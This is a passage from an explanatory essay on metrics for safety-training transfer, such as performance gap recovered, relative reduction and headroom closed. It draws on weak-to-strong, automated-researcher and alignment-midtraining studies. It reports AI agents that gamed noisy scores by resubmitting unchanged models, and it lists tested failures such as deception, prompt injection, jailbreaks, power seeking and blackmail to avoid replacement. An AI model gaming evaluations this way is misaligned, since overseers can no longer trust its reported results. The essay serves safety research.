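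The same logic applies to other overlaps. When the shifted items are translations of the in-distribution ones, all four results for a request should be kept together. To find out whether method A's share differs from method B's, a developer should use the same items for both methods in each round and record the difference between the two shares, because both shares depend on the same untrained model.

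### Performance gap recovered

The best-known ratio of this shape comes from research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated the problem at OpenAI by having small models supervise large ones. They first trained a small model on correct answers. They then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. They called the three resulting scores the weak, weak-to-strong and strong ceiling performance, and defined performance gap recovered (PGR) as

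PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

PGR is 0 when the large model does no better than its supervisor and 1 when it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. When the researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. On the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, large models usually recovered only about 10%. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding a training term that reinforced the large model's own confident answers raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

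PGR differs from the retained share mainly in its denominator, which is the gain that better training could have achieved on the same test set, rather than the gain that the same training achieved on another test set. A safety researcher can build a similar figure by replacing the weak supervisor with the untrained baseline, and the strong ceiling with a ceiling model trained directly on the shifted kind of data. If the ceiling model in the running example fails on 5% of the shifted items, the attainable gain is 25 points. Method A achieved 15 of these, or 60%, and method B achieved 10, or 40%.

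This version ranks A above B. It always ranks methods in the same order as their failure rates under the shift, provided that they share a baseline and a ceiling and that the ceiling model is safer than the baseline. The retained share can't guarantee this because each method has its own denominator. However, this version requires an additional training run on data from the shifted distribution, which a developer may not have.

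In the original PGR, the starting point is also a different model from the one the researchers train. A positive PGR means the large model beat its small supervisor, which it might have done without any training. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that large models trained by much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same models with no puzzle training.

Other researchers have since used the ratio. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) calls it a commonly adopted criterion. *What LLMs Know but Don't Say* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of the same form for statistical models trained on unrepresentative tables of data, such as medical records that leave out some groups of patients. Their method recovered on average 42% of the gap to a model trained on representative data. They chose public datasets on which unrepresentative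 or scarce data measurably hurt performance, which helps keep the denominator away from zero but limits the result to datasets of that kind.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) calculates PGR on shifted test images. For 11 of 19 types of image corruption, such as noise or blur, the large model did worse than its weak supervisor, so PGR was negative. A negative PGR is meaningful as long as the ceiling model is clearly better than the supervisor.

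### Ceilings that are too close or too low

That condition does not always hold. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) tested several pairs of models, including one in which Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B. They compared ordinary training on the supervisor's labels with a version in which they asked the supervisor each question in several forms and dropped the questions on which its answers varied most. The table shows accuracy for the Mistral-Llama pair on commonsense questions (HellaSwag), moral judgments (ETHICS) and school maths problems (GSM8K).

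| | HellaSwag | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 89.4% | 89.4% | 11.6% |
| Ordinary training | 86.6% | 66.9% | 9.2% |
| Training on filtered labels | 90.0% | 85.9% | 10.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 89.1% | 86.5% | 12.6% |
| PGR of ordinary training | about +900% | about +780% | −243% |

On the first two tests, the supervisor was more accurate than the ceiling. Guo and Yang call PGR invalid in such cases and print dashes, so the first two values in the bottom row are calculated here from their rounded accuracies. The dashes are right because these values are misleading. On ETHICS, ordinary training left the large model 22.5 points below its supervisor, but its PGR would be almost 800%. On HellaSwag, filtering produced the only student that beat the supervisor, and its PGR would be about −200%.

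The GSM8K value has the correct sign, but its size is misleading because the gap to the ceiling was only 1 point. The student was 2.4 points worse than its supervisor. Another pair had a gap of 1.6 points on the same test, so a gain of 0.4 points gave a PGR of 24%, and a further 0.3 points raised it to 43%.

PGR can also hide large differences in gain and accuracy, even when the gap is wide enough to measure well. In Lang, Huang and Li (2026), *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ordinary training on science questions gave almost the same PGR with two different supervisors, 46% and 45%. With the weaker supervisor, the large model gained 13.2 points over it and reached 77.9% accuracy. With the stronger one, it gained 4.3 points and reached 88.1%. The retained share has the same limitation, since a model that keeps 10 points of a 20-point gain and a model that keeps 2 points of a 4-point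 gain both retain 50%.

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) used three small models to supervise a large one on maths problems. On GSM8K, the paper's improved training method gained 30 points over one supervisor and 9 points over another, but the PGR values were similar, at 79% and 71%, because the second supervisor was already much closer to the ceiling. The paper states that the variation in PGR across supervisors gives no meaningful insight, so it reports accuracy in the main text instead. It still uses PGR as evidence that the improved method beat ordinary training under each supervisor, which is reasonable because both methods then have the same baseline and ceiling.

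The name "ceiling" is also misleading, because a model can exceed it. On the hardest maths problems in that study, the final model was more accurate than the ceiling model, which had learned only from correct solutions. A value above 100% can therefore be a real result, and it means that the comparison model was not the best possible.

### A claim of 91%

Safety papers often describe transfer in words. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour. The paper's summary of its findings says that the best methods significantly reduced the targeted behaviour and generalized to a held-out benchmark, to open-ended audits and to models up to 4.7 times larger, but it doesn't give the proportion of the improvement that was retained.

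*PRM-Free Security Alignment of Large Models via Red Teaming and Adversarial Training* (Du, 2025) does claim what sounds like a retained share. The paper describes a system that searches for successful attacks on a language model and then trains the model to resist them. It says the system keeps 91% of its effectiveness in new domains without retraining, and lists healthcare, finance, education and general-purpose use as the domains tested. But it doesn't define effectiveness or say which domains were new to the trained models. It also gives no failure rates by domain, no results for the untrained models in those domains and no number of test items.

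Without a definition, readers can't tell whether 91% is a ratio of gains or a ratio of final scores. Method A's model is safe on 90% of in-distribution items and 85% of shifted ones, so the ratio of its final scores is 94%, but its retained share of the gain is 30%. A ratio of final scores includes safe behavior that the untrained model already had. In the running example, the untrained model would get 175% by this measure, because it is safe on 70% of shifted items and only 40% of in-distribution ones.

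The rest of the paper does not settle the question. Its most prominent figure, an attack success rate of 68.2%, measures how well the system finds attacks, so higher is better and it can't serve as the trained model's failure rate. The paper also reports a robustness score of 82.5 for the full system, but gives no matching score for the untrained models and no breakdown by domain. According to its limitations section, the evaluation focused on general-purpose models and may not fully capture the security problems of fields such as medical diagnosis and financial decision-making. Those fields are close to two of the domains behind the 91% figure, so that figure is weak evidence of transfer even if Du calculated it as a true retained share.

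## Normalizing against the untrained baseline

Method A's retained share could never exceed 60%, because the untrained model had so few failures to remove under the shift. Dividing each gain by the baseline's failure rate on the same test set removes this limit. The result is the relative reduction, which is the fraction of the original failures that training eliminated:

relative reduction = (B − T) / B = 1 − T/B

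Here B and T are the failure rates of the untrained baseline and the trained model on one test set. The figure is 100% if the trained model never fails, 0% if the failure rate stays the same, and negative if the rate rises.

| | In distribution | Held-out shift |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 50 of 60 points, or 83% | 15 of 30 points, or 50% |
| Method B | 20 of 60 points, or 33% | 10 of 30 points, or 33% |

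When two methods share a baseline, the relative reduction under the shift is always larger for the one with the lower shifted failure rate. It therefore can't rank the less safe model higher, whereas the raw gap and the retained share both did.

That advantage disappears if an analyst measures how much of the effect carried over by dividing the shifted reduction by the in-distribution one. This ratio is 0.60 for A and 1.00 for B, so B ranks first again. B removed a third of failures on both test sets, while A removed five-sixths on the in-distribution requests and half on the shifted ones. Multiplying the ratio by B_shift/B_in, which is 0.5 here, gives the retained shares of 30% for A and 50% for B.

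Some papers report a fold reduction, B/T, instead. A's is 6-fold in distribution and 2-fold under the shift, and B's is 1.5-fold on both. Each figure can be calculated from the other, because the relative reduction equals 1 − 1/fold, but they look very different when failures are rare. Suppose a baseline fails on 60% of items and a developer lowers the trained model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, which is one fewer failure on a 200-item test set. The fold reduction doubles from 60 to 120, while the relative reduction rises from 98.3% to 99.2%.

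Headroom closed is the same idea for scores where higher is better. It divides the improvement by the distance from the baseline's score to a perfect score:

headroom closed = (trained score − baseline score) / (optimum − baseline score)

If the score is the share of safe responses and the optimum is 1, the trained score is 1 − T and the baseline score is 1 − B. The numerator becomes (1 − T) − (1 − B) = B − T, and the denominator becomes 1 − (1 − B) = B. Headroom closed is then (B − T)/B, which is the relative reduction.

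### Counting failures or counting safe responses

An analyst could also report the relative increase in the rate of safe responses. Method A raised that rate from 40% to 90% in distribution, an increase of 125%, and from 70% to 85% under the shift, an increase of 21%.

| | In distribution | Held-out shift | Shifted figure divided by in-distribution figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, fall in failures | 83% | 50% | 0.60 |
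| Method A, rise in safe responses | 125% | 21% | 0.17 |
| Method B, fall in failures | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Method B, rise in safe responses | 50% | 14% | 0.29 |

The same four failure rates therefore suggest that method B's effect carried over completely or that most of it was lost.

Medical statisticians have long known about this problem. A drug that lowers the death rate from 2% to 1% halves deaths but raises survival by only about 1%. Mindel Sheps asked in a 1958 paper whether researchers should count the living or the dead. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, credit her with a principled answer and use causal models to work out when it applies. Modrák (2023), in *Count the living or the dead?*, gives the rule as counting the dead when a treatment lowers the risk and the living when it raises the risk.

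Safety training is meant to lower the risk of failure, so the rule favours counting failures. To see why, suppose training fixes a fraction f of the items on which the untrained model fails and breaks none of the others. Then T = (1 − f) × B, and the relative reduction in failures is f whatever the baseline. The relative rise in safe responses is f × B/(1 − B), which depends heavily on the baseline. Method B fits this assumption with f = 1/3, and its rise in safe responses falls from 50% to 14% only because the untrained model already failed less often on the shifted requests.

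When training makes a model less safe, counting safe responses works better. Olmo-3-7B's failure rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, which is a relative "reduction" of −298%. Its safe responses fell from 94.2% to 76.9%, a loss of 18%. Someone who expected the same fourfold rise in failures in a language with a 30% baseline would predict a failure rate of 119%, which is impossible. Losing 18% of the safe responses there would give a failure rate of about 43%. (Log-odds treat failures and safe responses symmetrically, so they avoid the choice.)

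### A study that reports headroom closed

The summary of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) described transfer only in words, but the study reports headroom closed on the benchmarks that its AI agents were optimizing. The agents were built on Claude Opus 4.8, and their task was to fix the ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received its scores, then tried again.

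For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks whose names they knew but whose test items they never saw. The researchers held out another benchmark, which had to test the same underlying behaviour with different material, and told the agents nothing about its content.

For each benchmark b, they calculated

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (optimum_b − baseline_b)

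with an optimum of 1 and the untrained target model as the baseline. The table gives the best result for each failure, combined over the benchmarks that the agents were optimizing.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
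| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
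| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information improperly | 57% | Cases under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% | Unseen text-adventure games |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | Science questions |
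| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% | Conversations built on false premises |

The combined figure is a geometric mean. For k benchmarks, it is the k-th root of the product of the closed fractions:

(closed(1) × closed(2) × … × closed(k))^(1/k)

The researchers set the whole score to zero if a method leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline, so an agent can't succeed by greatly improving one benchmark and neglecting the others. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the same paper, gives an example in which the agents could use any training data but only plain supervised fine-tuning. Their best sycophancy method closed 37.0% of the headroom on one benchmark and 1.1% on another. The arithmetic mean of those two values is about 19%, but the geometric mean over the full set of benchmarks peaked at 4.5%.

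The geometric mean is also very sensitive to noise in the weakest result. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 5% of the headroom on three benchmarks scores 26%. If the last value drops to 1%, the score falls to 15%, and if it drops to zero, the score is zero. On a 200-item benchmark with a baseline of 50%, the change from 5% to zero is a difference of only five correct answers.

These scores are not comparable with performance gap recovered, which Anthropic used in an earlier experiment with automated researchers, because they use a perfect score as the optimum, which may be impossible for any model to reach. In one case from the newer study, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports that this training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed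 72%. If the released model's score is used as the optimum instead, the automated training closed about 90% of the gap.

### Transfer to the held-out tests

On the held-out benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. If training had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in a thousand tries, so we can be fairly confident that training helped. It is harder to judge how much it helped, because Chen and colleagues show the held-out scores as bars without printed values. The shifts also vary in difficulty. For power seeking and privacy violation, the held-out items come from a different part of a benchmark that the agents were already optimizing.

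The paper does give numbers from a second held-out test for deception and prompt injection. The test uses Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to tempt another into misbehaving, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. Chen and colleagues ran 100 audits on the selected method for each failure. The last column below shows their ratings converted into headroom closed, with a rating of 1 as the optimum.

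| | Headroom closed on optimized benchmarks (best method) | Audit rating before training | Audit rating after training | Headroom closed on audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 | 5.7 | 28% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 | 2.1 | 86% |

The two methods did almost equally well on the benchmarks, but on the audits the deception method achieved about a third of its benchmark result, while the prompt injection method did at least as well as on the benchmarks. This comparison is approximate, since the audited deception method was at the 99th percentile of the ranking and may have closed slightly less than 82% of the headroom on the benchmarks. Converting the audit ratings to headroom closed requires subtracting 1, the bottom of the scale, from the starting rating. Dividing the fall in the rating by the full starting rating would give 24% for the deception method and 76% for the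 prompt injection method, because relative reduction equals headroom closed only when a perfect model scores zero.

For deception, audit ratings also stopped improving as benchmark scores rose. A method near the middle of the ranking had an audit rating of 5.4, about the same as the selected method's 5.7. The lowest-ranked method audited improved every optimized benchmark at least slightly, but its audit rating of 8.1 was significantly worse than the untrained model's. Chen and colleagues present this leveling off as an open question because they audited only four methods for each of the two failures.

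#### Optimizing a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents need several benchmarks to find methods that generalize. One team worked on prompt injection and could optimize for only the Open Prompt Injection benchmark. The researchers then measured the team's best method on three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (optimized) | 70.9% |
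| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

The researchers conclude from the two Tensor Trust results that the method learned something specific to one benchmark. But their figure also shows that the method closed almost as much headroom on InjecAgent as on the benchmark it was optimized for. InjecAgent is the held-out benchmark for prompt injection in the main experiment. Success there is weak evidence that optimizing on several benchmarks produced more general training, because a method optimized on only one benchmark also succeeded.

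Their jailbreak experiment supports the conclusion better. Three teams each optimized a different benchmark. On the benchmark its team optimized, the typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom for HarmBench, 24.2% for JailbreakBench and 79.2% for StrongREJECT. On the benchmarks a team had not optimized, its winning method changed the average score by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results are hard to compare because the first set is reported as a share of headroom and the second as a change in score. A change of 0.03 would be 6% of the headroom from a baseline of 0.5 but 30% from a baseline of 0.9.

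The same experiment shows how easily refusals can inflate headroom closed. The researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the headroom, while the accepted ones closed 28.6%. One model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

#### The best of 150 attempts

Chen and colleagues warn that the agents' headline figures are biased upwards because each is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. They raise this when comparing the agents with human researchers, but the bias affects transfer figures too. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each score has a standard error of 4 points. The highest score will then be about 10 points too high on average. If every method really closes 60% of the headroom on both kinds of test, the winner will appear to close about 70% on the optimized benchmarks and 60%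 on the held-out one. This would look like a 10-point loss under the shift, although training transferred perfectly.

The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods differed in quality and a good one can win on merit. Some agents did try to exploit the noise, however. Of the 39 methods the researchers flagged as cheating, 26 involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Scoring the winning method again on fresh items from the optimized benchmarks would remove the bias, and the held-out result could then be compared with that second score.

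### Small baselines

Relative reduction becomes unreliable when the untrained model rarely fails. One reason is that training usually breaks some items while fixing others. If it fixes a fraction f of the failures and breaks a fraction h of the items that used to be safe, then

T = (1 − f) × B + h × (1 − B)

and the relative reduction is f − h × (1 − B)/B. The last term grows quickly as B shrinks. The next table shows what happens when training fixes half of the failures and breaks 2% of the safe items on every test set.

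| Baseline failure rate | Failure rate after training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30.8% | 49% |
| 30% | 16.4% | 45% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 12% |
| 2% | 3.0% | −48% |

Training has exactly the same effect in all four rows, but a developer who tested on the last two sets would conclude that it had barely transferred or had backfired. That conclusion is correct about safety on the 2% set, where the model does fail more often, but wrong about whether the model still fixes failures on unfamiliar requests.

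A judge's false alarms have a similar effect. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, a true fall from 4% to 2% will look like a fall from 5.9% to 4.0%, and the measured relative reduction will be 33% instead of 50%. With the same judge, a true fall from 60% to 30% will have a measured relative reduction of 48%.

Sampling error is the other problem. An approximate 95% interval for T/B comes from multiplying and dividing the estimate by e^(1.96 × s), where

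s = √((1 − T)/(nT) + (1 − B)/(nB))

and n is the number of items. Subtracting both ends from 1 gives an interval for the relative reduction. In every row below, training halves the failure rate on 200 items.

| Baseline | After training | 95% interval for the relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 26% to 66% |
| 15% | 7.5% | 10% to 72% |
| 10% | 5% | −4% to 76% |
| 4% | 2% | −63% to 85% |

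Pairing the items would usually narrow these intervals, as it does for the retained share. Without pairing, a developer with a 4% baseline would need about 1,800 items to match the precision of the first row.

#### Minimum baseline rates

Researchers can set a minimum baseline failure rate before they calculate any ratio. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 0.9, which means a failure rate above 10% when the score is the share of safe answers. It also required at least 25 items and a score above 0.05, because a model that almost never succeeds may lack the ability to do the task.

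The limits are sensible but loose. With 25 items and a baseline failure rate just above 10%, one answer accounts for almost 40% of the headroom. With about 200 items, the average for benchmarks in the study, one answer would account for about 5%. Even then, as the table shows, a drop in the failure rate from 10% to 5% would be hard to distinguish from no change. A minimum baseline failure rate of 15% would be enough to detect a halving with 200 items.

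Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, uses a more general rule, reporting a ratio only when the confidence interval of its denominator excludes zero. This rules out the worst cases, but a baseline of 4% on 200 items would still pass, since its interval runs from about 1% to 7%. The relative reduction from that baseline would be almost uninformative.

Whether a baseline meets a minimum also depends on which questions are asked. Nadaf studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. He notes that the researchers who discovered the effect found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Under a 10% minimum, a ratio could be reported for the eight questions but not for the 48. Nadaf therefore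 never combines rates from different sets of questions in the same ratio.

His main result shows what happens at the other end of the calculation, when the final rate is zero. He identified a set of directions in a model's internal activity that represent a reckless persona, and removed them throughout the training on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers was 27.7% without this step and 0.0% with it. The relative reduction is 100% and the fold reduction is infinite, but neither figure reflects the limited number of questions. When a model never fails on n independent items, a common rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% interval at 3/n. Counting each of Nadaf's 83 questions once gives 3.6%, so a cautious reader could claim a relative reduction of at least 87% and a fold reduction of at least 8. (This is probably too cautious, because the model answered every question several times.)

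#### Small headroom and the geometric mean

A dimension with little room for improvement is an even bigger problem in a geometric mean, because the total is zero if any dimension fails to improve. When the automated researchers worked on ten failures at once, the study replaced the plain geometric mean with a coverage-weighted version, which is the geometric mean over only the dimensions that improved, multiplied by the share of dimensions that improved. If a method closes 40% of the headroom on nine dimensions and makes no progress on the tenth, the plain score is zero and the coverage-weighted score is 0.9 × 40%, or 36%.

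The authors say that most of the ten dimensions were already close to the safest rating before training. This doesn't fit the two open models very well, because their average audit ratings before training were 6.20 and 6.54 on a scale from 1 to 10. The new formula is still a reasonable choice, since a method that helps with nine problems out of ten should not score the same as one that helps with none. However, it treats a dimension that got worse like one that stayed the same, so the authors separately rejected any method that made a dimension significantly worse.

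### The criticism from education research

Physics teachers use the same formula to measure learning. In 1998, Richard Hake compared introductory physics courses by their normalized gain:

normalized gain = (score after the course − score before) / (100% − score before)

This is headroom closed with the untrained model replaced by a class that has not yet taken the course.

Critics in education research object that the formula favours groups with high starting scores. If one class improves from 20% to 40% and another from 70% to 90%, both gain 20 points, but their normalized gains are 25% and 67%. A teaching method could then look better than another only because its students already knew more.

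In the running example, the shifted test set is the group with the high starting score. The untrained model is safe on 70% of shifted items and 40% of in-distribution ones, so a gain of 10 points counts as 33% under the shift and 17% in distribution. Method B gained half as many points on the shifted set as in distribution, but its ratio is a perfect 1.00 because the denominator is also half as large under the shift. A critic of normalized gain would say that B kept half of its effect and that the rest of the ratio comes from the formula.

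Defenders of the formula reply that points near the top of the scale are harder to gain, because the questions a strong class still gets wrong tend to be the difficult ones. They also argue that a link between starting scores and normalized gains does not prove the formula is biased, because students with stronger reasoning skills may know more before a course and also learn more from it.

Neither side can be right for every kind of safety training, but developers can check which view fits their own data. They can sample several answers to each shifted request from the untrained model, group the requests by how often that model fails, and measure the effect of training in each group. If training removes about the same fraction of failures in every group, such as a third, the relative reduction is a fair way to compare test sets with different baselines. If it removes about the same number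 of percentage points in every group, the gain in points is the better measure, as the critics argue.

Developers should use one batch of the untrained model's answers to select requests and a separate batch to measure the baseline. Suppose an untrained model fails half the time on every request in a collection. A developer samples one answer per request, keeps only the requests the model failed, and uses those same answers as the baseline, so the measured failure rate is 100%. If the developer runs the same untrained model again, it will fail on about 50% of the remaining requests, which looks like a 50% relative reduction even though no training took place. Jailbreak collections can have this flaw if their makers kept the prompts that worked on a particular model and then used the answers from that selection as the model's baseline.

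## What counts as the untrained baseline

Researchers have to choose which model to use as the untrained baseline, because a model passes through several stages before deployment. Developers pretrain it on text, teach it to follow instructions, train it for safety and often add a system prompt and filters. Researchers can compare the finished model with a version from any earlier stage, or train another model just for the comparison.

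| Baseline | What the gain over it includes |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | All later training, including learning to answer as an assistant |
| Instruction-tuned model before safety training | Safety training, plus any effect of simply training for longer |
| Matched control | The safety content of the training |
| Model trained on opposite content | The difference between showing safe and unsafe behaviour |
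| Undefended system | Safety training, system prompt and filters together |

The models trained in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) show how much the choice of baseline matters. The study pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the text about AI in their training data. One model's data included synthetic documents about AI systems that resist a temptation to misbehave. Another's included documents about AI systems that give in, and a third's had no added documents. All three models then received the same instruction and safety training.

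Each test question describes a scenario and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. The researchers wrote the documents around one set of questions, which is the in-distribution test here. They wrote none for a second set, drawn from textbook material, which is the held-out shift. After all its training, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action on 9.3% of the first set and 7.1% of the second. The table compares that model with four baselines.

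| Baseline | Baseline failure rates (in distribution, shift) | Gains in points | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no added documents | 44.7%, 39.6% | 35.4, 32.5 | 92% |
| Same later training, no added documents | 33.5%, 31.3% | 24.2, 24.2 | 100% |
| Same later training, documents about misaligned AI | 20.9%, 14.5% | 11.6, 7.4 | 64% |
| Undefended: no added documents, plainer system prompt | 41.0%, 38.8% | 31.7, 31.7 | 100% |

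Every row uses the same finished model, but its gain under the shift ranges from 7.4 to 32.5 points and its retained share ranges from 64% to 100%.

Using the pretrained model as the baseline gives the largest gain because the gain then includes the effect of ordinary instruction and safety training as well as that of the documents. The pretrained model is also an awkward baseline because it has not yet learned to answer questions as an assistant, so its choices depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Some wordings pushed these models towards whichever option came first, so Tice and colleagues averaged over eight formats.

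The second row comes closest to a matched control, since the added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. The last row combines the effect of the documents with that of a different system prompt. The finished model was told to be helpful, honest and harmless, while the baseline was told only that it was an AI assistant. In distribution, changing the prompt lowers the failure rate by 7.5 points for the model without the added documents, but by only 3.1 points for the model with them. The prompt's share of the 31.7-point gain therefore depends on which model is used to measure it. This baseline doesn't isolate the effect of training, though a company can still use it to assess how safe its product is.

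These retained shares are high partly because the shift is mild. The same AI model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format.

### Opposite content in OpenAI's midtraining study

In March 2026, OpenAI tested the same documents on more distant tasks. Its researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. They trained the first on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, or about 340 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the second on the same number of documents about misaligned AI. The third skipped this step, called midtraining because it falls between pretraining and the final stages.

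All three versions then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The three versions scored similarly on science and programming tests, so differences in general ability probably don't explain the safety results.

The first tests used two-option questions that Tice and colleagues had written. The version trained on aligned documents did best, the one without documents came second, and the one trained on misaligned documents came last. The differences were smaller on the textbook questions.

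The second group contained seven chat tests, including tests of compliance with a written behaviour policy, deception in real ChatGPT conversations and willingness to blackmail someone to avoid replacement. On all seven, both versions with extra documents scored at least as well as the version without them. Someone who compared only the aligned-document version with the version that skipped midtraining would conclude that alignment midtraining transfers to chat, at least on some tests.

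But on five of the seven tests, the version trained on misaligned documents did about as well as the one trained on aligned documents. Most of the apparent transfer disappears when the misaligned version is the baseline. In the other two tests, the aligned documents produced the safer model on the blackmail test, while the misaligned documents produced the safer model on a benchmark of hard trade-offs involving human well-being.

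The third group of tests ran the models as agents. In some tasks the models could secretly break rules, and in others they could pass programming problems only by cheating. The three versions did not differ significantly on average across these tests. The aligned-document version did best on tests of log falsification and collusion between agents, and worst on a test that involved verifying long documents.

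The researchers tentatively suggest that both sets of documents make alignment failures more salient to the model, which might help it learn good behaviour from later reinforcement learning. They also suggest that the documents may teach a model to recognise safety tests. Either explanation would fit the chat results, because both sets discuss the same risks.

A simpler explanation is also possible. The version without documents skipped about 340 million tokens of training, so it is not a matched control. Some of the difference could come from extra training on any text at all. A fourth version, trained on the same number of neutral documents, would have helped to separate these explanations. With F for the failure rate of each version, the gain from aligned documents would split into three parts:

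F_none − F_aligned = (F_none − F_neutral) + (F_neutral − F_average) + (F_misaligned − F_aligned)/2

F_average is the mean of F_aligned and F_misaligned. The first part is the effect of extra training, the second the effect of the topic, and the third the effect of showing good behaviour instead of bad. The split assumes that good and bad examples have equal and opposite effects, which may not be true.

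Without a neutral version, the first two parts merge into one effect that both sets of documents share. The next table applies this shorter split to the models that Tice and colleagues trained, using in-distribution failure rates after all later training. The results depend on when the researchers added the documents, which they did at different times.

| When the models read the documents | Total gain | Shared by both sets of documents | From good rather than bad examples |
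|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 24.2 points | 18.4 | 5.8 |
| During midtraining only | 19.7 points | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| After midtraining | 24.1 points | 7.5 | 16.6 |

In the first row, even the model trained throughout on documents about misaligned AI ended up safer than the model with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove, which resembles the salience explanation. In the other two rows, most of the gain depends on whether the documents show good or bad behaviour. These models answered questions close to the documents, so the result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that the same difference faded on more distant tests. The exact split is uncertain because each model had only one training run.

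A model trained on examples with the opposite content is a poor substitute for an untrained one. If the opposite content makes the model worse, the comparison overstates the benefit of safety training. If both kinds of content help, the comparison leaves out their shared benefit, which a developer might want. It tests only whether the model learned from the behaviour in the examples.

### Matched controls

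Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, did include the missing control. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, while control models read the same number of tokens of unrelated text. All the models then trained on examples of correct dispatching, which demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules.

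On the two rules missing from the examples, GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) made the right choice 53% of the time if it had read the documents about the charter. The control did so 19% of the time, presumably through luck or what it had learned from the other rules, so the documents account for 34 of the 53 points. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%, a difference of only 11 points.

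The retained share is useless here because the documents' in-distribution gain was zero. Both the control and the charter models fully followed the five demonstrated rules. This can happen whenever the matched control receives the same fine-tuning as the trained model and that fine-tuning is enough to teach the correct behavior in familiar cases. Researchers then have to report the gain under the shift directly.

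Matching the number of tokens leaves other differences in place. The control models were trained on general text, so the 34-point gain may come partly from knowing the fictional world, not just its rules. Baines and colleagues dealt with this by adding an opposite-content comparison, a second set of documents in which dispatchers maximise profit. These documents followed the same plan of titles, audiences and formats as the charter documents. The AI model that drew up the plan was given neither rule, so it couldn't build either into the titles.

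They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on cases where the charter and the profit motive favour the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents differed in little except the rule, so this is good evidence that the models learned from the documents' content.

Even a careful study can use a less closely matched baseline in a side experiment. In one that replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, the charter model's midtraining used 190 million tokens and the control's used 50 million. The models still differed by 8 points without written-out reasoning, and the extra midtraining could account for some of that difference.

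Two studies covered in later sections also use matched controls. OpenAI trained a compute-matched baseline for its work on beneficial behaviour. The control for bias-augmented consistency training (a method for making answers depend less on hints in the question) was a model trained on its own answers.

### When the training prompts change as well

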